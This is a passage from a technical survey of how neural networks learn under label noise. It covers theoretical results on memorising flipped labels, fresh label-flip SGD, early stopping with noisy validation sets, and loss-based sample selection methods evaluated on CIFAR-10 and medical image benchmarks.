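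Their main theorem requires the angle $\theta$ between $a+b$ and $a-b$ to satisfy $\cos\theta<1/2$. This condition comes from a bound under which no example has more than about twice the influence of another. If the signals of the two classes overlap by $\cos\theta$, examples from the other class can affect a filter up to $2\cos\theta$ times as much as examples from its own class. Its own class is certain to have the larger effect only if $2\cos\theta<1$. The same bound prevents flipped examples from having many times the influence of clean ones, as they do in Stage II, so the theorem does not cover such a stage.

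For larger overlaps, they use a different argument with stricter conditions, which leaves a gap between the cases proven benign and those proven harmful. Their simulations used a flip rate of 0.1 and $\cos\theta=0.8$, an overlap that the main theorem doesn't cover. Test accuracy still changed along the lines that the main theorem predicts as they varied $n$, $d$ and the signal length, so the restriction on the angle may not matter much in practice.

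### Why a label that keeps changing cannot be memorised

In all of these settings, a wrong label stays wrong throughout training. Huang and colleagues instead start with correct labels and choose again at every step which ones to flip. They use this method, described earlier, to remedy a weak signal in a network with a squared ReLU.

Suppose that an example's margin, measured against its correct label, is $F$, and that its label is flipped with probability $p$ at each step. With the correct label, the example pushes its margin up with strength $1/(1+e^F)$. With the flipped label, it pushes the margin down with strength $1/(1+e^{-F})$. On average, the two balance when

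$$\frac{1-p}{1+e^F}=\frac{p}{1+e^{-F}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad F=\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For $p=0.1$ this margin is 2.2. Above it, the rare flips lower the margin more than the usual labels raise it, because the network is confidently wrong whenever a flip occurs. When a label is permanently flipped, no correct labels counteract it, so the margin on the wrong label can grow without limit.

The signal keeps growing despite this balance because the average push is slightly above zero. If it were exactly zero, the signal would stop too. With the squared ReLU, each step changes a filter's response by a percentage, and a response that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower. The response to a noise patch therefore needs a slightly positive average push to stay level. The signal receives the same average push, because each example pushes its signal and noise patches with the same influence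 and the same sign error. But the signal's ups and downs largely cancel across examples, so it grows.

This rough calculation, which is not the published argument, suggests that the effect occurs as long as noise patches are longer than the signal, but much more slowly when steps are small. Halving the step size cuts the signal's growth per step to about a quarter, whereas in the published proof it cuts growth only to half. To show that the noise coefficients stay bounded, Huang and colleagues treat them as a supermartingale, a random sequence that does not rise on average, and limit its chance excursions.

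Their theorem requires $p$ to be below a small constant, and also above a minimum of order $\log d/\sqrt{mn}$, so that enough flips occur. The error on new inputs is then at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$ for some constant $C$, a bound that is useful only if $d$ is much larger than $n^2$. The training loss does not approach zero. In a simulation with 200 examples, patches of 2,000 numbers and $p=0.1$, it oscillated around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Reaching a low test error takes more steps than ordinary gradient descent needs to fit its training labels.

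Huang and colleagues saw a similar benefit with VGG-16 when they added noise to the fine detail of CIFAR-10 images. The advantage over ordinary gradient descent increased with the amount of noise.

None of this shows that random flipping repairs a data set that already contains wrong labels. If an example's recorded label is permanently wrong, additional flips with $p=0.1$ still leave it wrong 90% of the time. By the calculation above, training would increase the network's margin in favour of the wrong label until it reached about 2.2. The flips would limit the network's confidence in the wrong label but would not stop the network from memorising it.

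### From lazy training to feature learning

Fresh label noise can also move a network out of the lazy regime, in which the weights stay near their starting values. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*. The effect does not depend on signal and noise patches.

Their network has no ReLU and predicts a number instead of a class:

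$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\langle w_i,x\rangle .$$

Training adjusts both the first-layer weights $w_i$ and the output weights $a_i$. Each step uses one randomly chosen example and adds $+\nu$ or $-\nu$ to its target. Without this noise, a network with these starting weights would stay in the lazy regime.

We can see the mechanism from a single step. Let $e$ be the difference between the prediction and the noisy target. The step changes $w_i$ by $-\eta e\,a_i x$ and $a_i$ by $-\eta e\langle w_i,x\rangle$. When we calculate the change in $\|w_i\|^2-a_i^2$, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel and leave

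$$-\eta^2e^2\Big(\langle w_i,x\rangle^2-a_i^2\|x\|^2\Big).$$

The output weights start small in a wide network, so the bracket is usually positive. They also stay small, so $\|w_i\|$ has to shrink. With fresh noise, the error $e$ is typically at least about $\nu$ in size however well the network has learned, so $\|w_i\|$ keeps shrinking. If the targets were exact, $e$ would approach zero as the network fitted the data, and the shrinking would stop.

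The researchers call this Phase I. They define leaving the lazy regime as moving by more than $1/\sqrt m$ from the starting weights, and prove that every hidden unit does so within

$$T_1=\frac{384\sqrt{\log m}}{\nu^2\eta^2\sqrt m}$$

steps. In Phase II, the small weights turn towards the direction of the true solution and then grow until the network fits the data. Both phases thus concern the size and direction of the weights, unlike the two stages of Han and colleagues, which concern the order in which the network fits clean and flipped examples.

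The proof doesn't fully connect the two phases. The theorem for Phase I shows only that the weights leave the area immediately around their starting point, but Phase II begins with weights no larger than $\sqrt\eta$. To link the phases, the researchers replace the actual changes in the output weights with a simple random process and show that the average squared size of the first-layer weights then becomes small. They also analyse Phase II without label noise. The step size must be below $1/C^{96}$ for a large constant $C$, which is far smaller than the step sizes used in practice.

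In more realistic experiments, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained wide residual networks on 64 CIFAR-10 images, with and without fresh label noise. The loss curves closely followed those of a linearised network when there was no noise, but differed clearly when noise was added, and the first-layer weights then shrank. On the full CIFAR-10, fresh label flips with probabilities of 5% to 20% raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 by about 1.5 percentage points. That comparison left out momentum and weight decay, which are standard in image training. Weight decay shrinks the weights directly, so some of the benefit might disappear in a normal training run.

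### Deeper networks, more classes and other kinds of flips

Kou et al., Meng et al. and Huang et al. all leave deeper networks to future work. An experiment from *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) suggests how the late stage might differ in them. A network with two hidden layers learned modular addition and multiplication from training data in which 32% of the answers were wrong. At various points during training, the researchers trained a separate kernel predictor on the outputs of a hidden layer. The predictor trained on the second layer's outputs did not get worse as the network overfitted. The useful features therefore survived, and at least part of the damage must have come from how the network combined them. This cannot happen in the two-patch model, because its output weights are fixed.

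None of these theorems covers more than two classes, but the early growth rate is easy to extend. Suppose that there are $K$ equally common classes and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$. In the first steps, the signal's advantage is then proportional to the share of correct labels minus the share of any one wrong label:

$$1-\tau-\frac{\tau}{K-1}.$$

For two classes this is $1-2\tau$. For ten classes it stays positive up to a flip rate of 90%, which agrees with the results on handwritten digits in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*.

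Flips that depend on the input have received less attention. *Random Feature Amplification* allows the flip probability to vary with the input, and even lets an adversary choose which labels to corrupt. Its network still recovers the true classes if the overall share of wrong labels is small enough. The clusters are tight and correct labels dominate each of them, so the corrupted examples cannot form a pattern of their own. The guarantee applies only when training stops early.

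## Can stopping early or discarding high-loss examples avoid the damage?

At the end of Stage I, the network has learned the signal but has not yet fitted the wrong labels. We could stop training there, or use the network's losses at that point to find the flipped examples and remove them. Proposition 4.3 in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* supports both remedies. At step $T_1$, the test error satisfies

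$$P\big(y f(W^{(T_1)},x)<0\big)\le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{d}{C'n}\Big)$$

for some constant $C'>0$. At the same step, every clean example has a loss of at most $\log 2$ and every flipped one has a loss of at least $\log 2$.

This bound holds for the same test inputs as the lower bound, including their reused noise patches. At $T_1$ every signal coefficient is larger than every noise coefficient, so a reused patch can't outweigh the signal, and only the new noise $\zeta$ can cause a mistake. A filter's response to new noise has a standard deviation of order $\sqrt{n/d}$, while the signal's margin over the reused noise is a constant. A mistake therefore requires a response of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations, which has a probability of roughly the exponential in the bound.

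Han and colleagues say that the bound applies to stopping at any time up to $T_1$, but the proposition covers only stopping at $T_1$. A network stopped after zero steps would just be guessing.

With two classes, the threshold of $\log 2$ is the loss at a margin of zero, so the selection rule keeps the examples whose labels match the network's predictions and discards the rest. Its selections are only as accurate as those predictions. With more than two classes, a loss of $\log 2$ still corresponds to a probability of one half for the observed label, so the loss can exceed the threshold even when a ten-class network predicts that label.

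The worked example from the earlier sections shows how long the rule keeps working. The table follows one clean and one flipped example, with the calculation extended to step 200:

| Step | Margin, clean | Loss, clean | Margin, flipped | Loss, flipped | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.95 | 0.13 | −1.37 | 1.60 | Clean only |
| 20 | 2.44 | 0.08 | −0.68 | 1.09 | Clean only |
| 35 | 2.72 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.68 | Both |
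| 200 | 4.33 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.10 | Both |

At step 200 the flipped example still has about eight times the loss of the clean one, so a much lower threshold would separate them if all clean examples were identical, as this calculation assumes. In real data, their losses vary so widely that some clean examples have higher losses than some flipped ones. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, the F-score of a fixed loss threshold (a measure combining precision and recall) fell from 0.49 at epoch 10 to 0.29 at epoch 60.

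### Finding the stopping time

Nobody can compute $T_1$ for a real data set, so Han and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy on held-out validation data peaks. They don't prove that this peak occurs near $T_1$, and it may not be visible in their model. Held-out examples normally contain new noise patches. For the simulated data, we estimated an error below $10^{-7}$ on such inputs, even after the classifier has fitted every wrong label. Validation accuracy would therefore stay near 100% throughout Stage II, and the damage would show up only on near-copies of training inputs.

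In many real image classifiers, accuracy on new images does fall during memorisation, so a validation set has something to detect. It usually contains wrong labels too, because it comes from the same source as the training set. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability $\tau$ and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$ classes. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, extend the two-class formula for measured error to this case. A model with true error $e$ has an expected measured error of

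$$\tau+\Big(1-\frac{K\tau}{K-1}\Big)e .$$

The factor in brackets is positive as long as $\tau$ is below $(K-1)/K$, so the model with the lowest true error also has the lowest expected measured error. With ten classes and 40% flips, true errors of 10% and 20% become measured errors of 45.6% and 51.1%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks by almost half.

This is only true in expectation. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, calculate that, with 99% probability, accuracy measured on 1,000 validation examples overstates a given model's expected accuracy on noisy labels by at most 4.8 percentage points. They conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable. But when 40% of labels are flipped, a 4.8-point difference in measured accuracy corresponds to a difference in true accuracy of 8.6 points with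 ten classes and 24 points with two.

Comparing two checkpoints (saved states of the network) is easier than measuring the accuracy of either one, because both are tested on the same validation examples, but wrong labels can still hide a small difference. For example, two checkpoints might disagree on 100 of 1,000 validation examples, with one right on 60 of these and the other on 40. If there are two classes and 40% of the labels are wrong, the better checkpoint will match the observed labels on about 52 of the 100, give or take 5. It will therefore get the higher validation score only about two times in three. With 10,000 examples and the same proportions, this rises to about nine times in ten.

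### When flip rates differ between classes

Unequal flip rates can reverse the ranking of two models by validation error, however large the validation set is. Suppose 40% of positive examples are mislabelled and all negative examples are labelled correctly. Model A misclassifies 10% of the positive examples and no negative ones. Model B misclassifies 4% of the negative examples and no positive ones.

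| Model | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 21% |
| B | 2% | 22% |

A scores better on the validation set because a mistake on a positive example adds only a fifth as much to the measured error as a mistake on a negative one. Toner and Storkey proved that equal, symmetric flips are the only kind of label noise that guarantees the right choice for every set of models. For unequal flips, Chen and colleagues proved a weaker result, that a perfect classifier still gets the best expected score if the correct label is the most common one within every class. This doesn't help much when all the candidates are imperfect.

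Toner and Storkey found that a noisy validation set can select a poor decision tree. They swapped 42% of the labels between pairs of classes and used a validation set with the same noise to choose the tree's depth. The chosen tree was 18% less accurate than the best one. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, its accuracy on noisy labels and its accuracy on clean labels peaked at almost the same time.

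Toner and Storkey then compared early stopping using noisy and clean validation sets, on ten data sets with six loss functions. Stopping with the noisy set did as well as with the clean one, within the uncertainty, in 93% of cases, and better than training for the full number of epochs in 75%. They write that their theory does not explain this success under asymmetric flips. One possible reason is that successive checkpoints of a single network differ mainly in how much they have memorised, whereas the counterexamples involve models that make different kinds of mistakes.

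On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric flips, training to the end beat early stopping with all six loss functions, even when the validation labels were correct. Choosing a checkpoint by its performance on clean validation data should rarely select one that is clearly worse than the last. The problem was probably the stopping rule, which ended training after ten epochs without improvement, before a later rise in performance.

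### How well does early stopping work in practice?

Medical images provide a harder test, because some collections contain real labelling mistakes. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained ResNet-50 networks on seven collections and recorded test accuracy at three points: at the best epoch, at the epoch chosen by noisy validation, and over the last few epochs. These are their results for ordinary training on four of the collections:

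| Collection | Wrong labels | Best epoch | Chosen by noisy validation | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 50%, symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| PathMNIST | 50%, dependent on the image | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| DRTiD (retinas) | By healthcare workers | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Kaggle DR+ (retinas) | From clinical practice | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | From automatic reading of reports | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

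With symmetric flips, early stopping prevented nearly all the damage. It still helped on the retinal images, but on CheXpert the epoch selected using noisy validation labels was worse than the final epochs. A systematic bias in the CheXpert labels may explain this, since the benchmark counts a finding as absent if the report describes it as uncertain.

A validation set also takes examples away from training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, a stopping rule that needs no held-out data. It counts how many training predictions change from one epoch to the next, averages the count over several epochs, and stops training when that average reaches its first minimum. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric flips, a network stopped this way reached 81.6% test accuracy. Holding out 5% of the data for validation gave 80.3%, and holding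 out 30% gave 77.4%.

In the two-patch model, predictions would also start to change again when the network begins to fit flipped examples, but predictions for clean examples would stay the same. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that after the minimum the network stopped classifying more than half of the clean training examples consistently. Nothing in the theorem corresponds to this inconsistency, which may partly explain why test accuracy falls.

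Even the best checkpoint can be poor. When flips depended on the image, the checkpoint Label Wave chose was within one percentage point of the best epoch's accuracy at every flip rate from 20% to 80%. But the best epoch's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 20.6% over that range.

Another stopping rule needs no validation data and uses the average "statistical complexity" of the predictions, which is low when the network is completely unsure or completely certain. Training stops when this average peaks. According to *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, the rule matched established ones at flip rates of up to 40% on MNIST, but lost much more accuracy at 60% and above. At those higher rates, the peak came during memorisation, so training stopped too late.

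### Networks that don't need early stopping

The large, deep image classifiers that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained barely got worse late in training, so they may not need early stopping. They did best on new pictures of cats and dogs after fitting all the random labels, which were on pictures of cars. The result was similar when the random labels were on pictures of cats and dogs instead.

The theory by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová shows how this can happen in a kernel method. The kernel has a linear part, which learns the shared rule, and a higher-order part, which can adjust the output on each training input with almost no effect on new inputs. Their formulas imply that the fully trained kernel treats new inputs like a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The strength of this penalty is

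$$b=\frac{\text{strength of the higher-order part}}{\text{strength of the linear part}} .$$

If $b$ is too small, the wrong labels distort the linear part and early stopping helps. If $b$ is too large, test error falls until the end of training, but a kernel with a smaller $b$ would do better. At one value in between, the fully trained kernel has a lower test error than any kernel in the family at any earlier time.

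These experiments resemble the two-patch model with new noise, where memorised labels hardly affect new inputs. Han and colleagues' lower bound applies to reused noise, so it doesn't conflict with the experiments, but their general advice to stop at $T_1$ does, at least for large image classifiers.

### Selecting examples by their loss

Early stopping also prevents the network from learning difficult but correctly labelled examples. Sample selection tries to avoid this by continuing to train on examples whose labels look correct. Flipping labels afresh at every step does less than sample selection, because it only limits the network's confidence in a permanently wrong label.

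Co-teaching, a method from 2018, trains two networks at once. In each small batch, each network trains on the examples that have the lowest losses under the other network. The exchange is meant to keep a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. Early-learning regularisation, which Liu, Razavian and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps all the examples but adds a term to the loss that holds the predictions close to a running average of earlier ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yuan and colleagues, this method reached 90.5% accuracy, about nine points more than ordinary training with the same stopping rule.

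Co-teaching did well on PathMNIST, where the classes are of similar size and Ma and colleagues told the method how many labels were wrong. When half of the labels were wrong in a way that depended on the image, its accuracy in the last epochs was 86.5%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. Using noisy validation to choose the epoch raised these figures to 89.6% and 76.3%. But when the flips were symmetric, as in the theorem, early stopping was enough without co-teaching. Ordinary training with noisy validation reached 93.0%, and co-teaching reached only 87.7%.

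### Rare classes and hard examples

With 20% of the labels wrong in DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images in which one class is much larger than the others, co-teaching did worse than ordinary training (73.1% against 80.0% in the last epochs). Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled example from two of the smaller classes because those examples had higher losses than most mislabelled ones. It never classified a test image from either class correctly.

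The two-patch model suggests why, since the signal's early lead depends on how many examples share it. In the simulation, with 50 examples per class, the signal coefficient at first grows 16 times as fast as the average noise coefficient, but in a class of three examples it would grow no faster.

Co-teaching also did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets with real label errors. On DRTiD, with the epoch chosen on noisy validation data, it reached 36.9%, while ordinary training reached 59.4%. These datasets have both unequal class sizes and unknown error rates, so we can't tell from these results which did more harm.

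Ma and colleagues adapted DISC, a selection method that also relabels some rejected examples, by giving each class its own threshold and changing the loss. These changes raised its accuracy on DRTiD in the last epochs from 45.2% to 57.2%. With noisy validation, the adapted version reached 58.2%, slightly below ordinary training.

Hard examples cause similar problems even when the classes are the same size. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people, using a set of labels that is 40% wrong. Over the first 30 epochs, some correctly labelled dogs had average losses as high as those of cats mislabelled as dogs. A loss threshold low enough to discard those cats would also discard these dogs.

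Their method instead tracks how the network's confidence in each class changes during training. For a correctly labelled dog, confidence in "dog" usually rises faster than confidence in any other class, even if the loss is still high. For a cat with the wrong label, confidence in "cat" rises slightly faster than confidence in that label. Adding this test to existing selection methods let them keep more of the hard examples without admitting many more wrong labels.

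Loss can also separate clean and mislabelled examples poorly when the features are pretrained. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on the fixed features of DINOv2, a large image model. The loss distributions of clean and mislabelled examples overlapped by 53% to 61%. At 61% overlap, the share of clean examples rejected and the share of mislabelled examples accepted add up to at least 61%, whatever the loss threshold. Under Proposition 4.3, this sum would be zero at $T_1$.

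### Mistakes that depend on the input

Han and colleagues assume that flips are random within each class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) measures departures from this assumption by how much the flip probability varies between inputs of the same class, which is zero for random flips.

As with the mislabelled digits, a network can learn a pattern in such mistakes early. If annotators label 100 blurred wolves as dogs, the network may soon learn that blurred wolves are dogs. The mislabelled wolves then have low losses, so sample selection keeps them. A validation set from the same annotators contains the same mistakes, so learning the rule improves the network's validation score.

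*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes a case in which noisy validation labels gave the less accurate of two models a higher score. In a version of CIFAR-10, 40% of both the training and the validation labels were wrong in a way that depended on the image. A network trained with co-teaching was 69.9% accurate on correct labels but only 45.9% on the noisy validation labels. A second model scored higher on the noisy labels but lower on the correct ones.

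Human mistakes don't always have such a strong pattern. On CIFAR-10N, Pan and colleagues measured which label the training updates favoured for each image. Early in training, the updates favoured the true class most strongly, even for mislabelled images, and only later did they favour the observed label most strongly. Label Wave also worked well on these labels, selecting an epoch with 76.0% test accuracy, compared with 76.2% at the best epoch.
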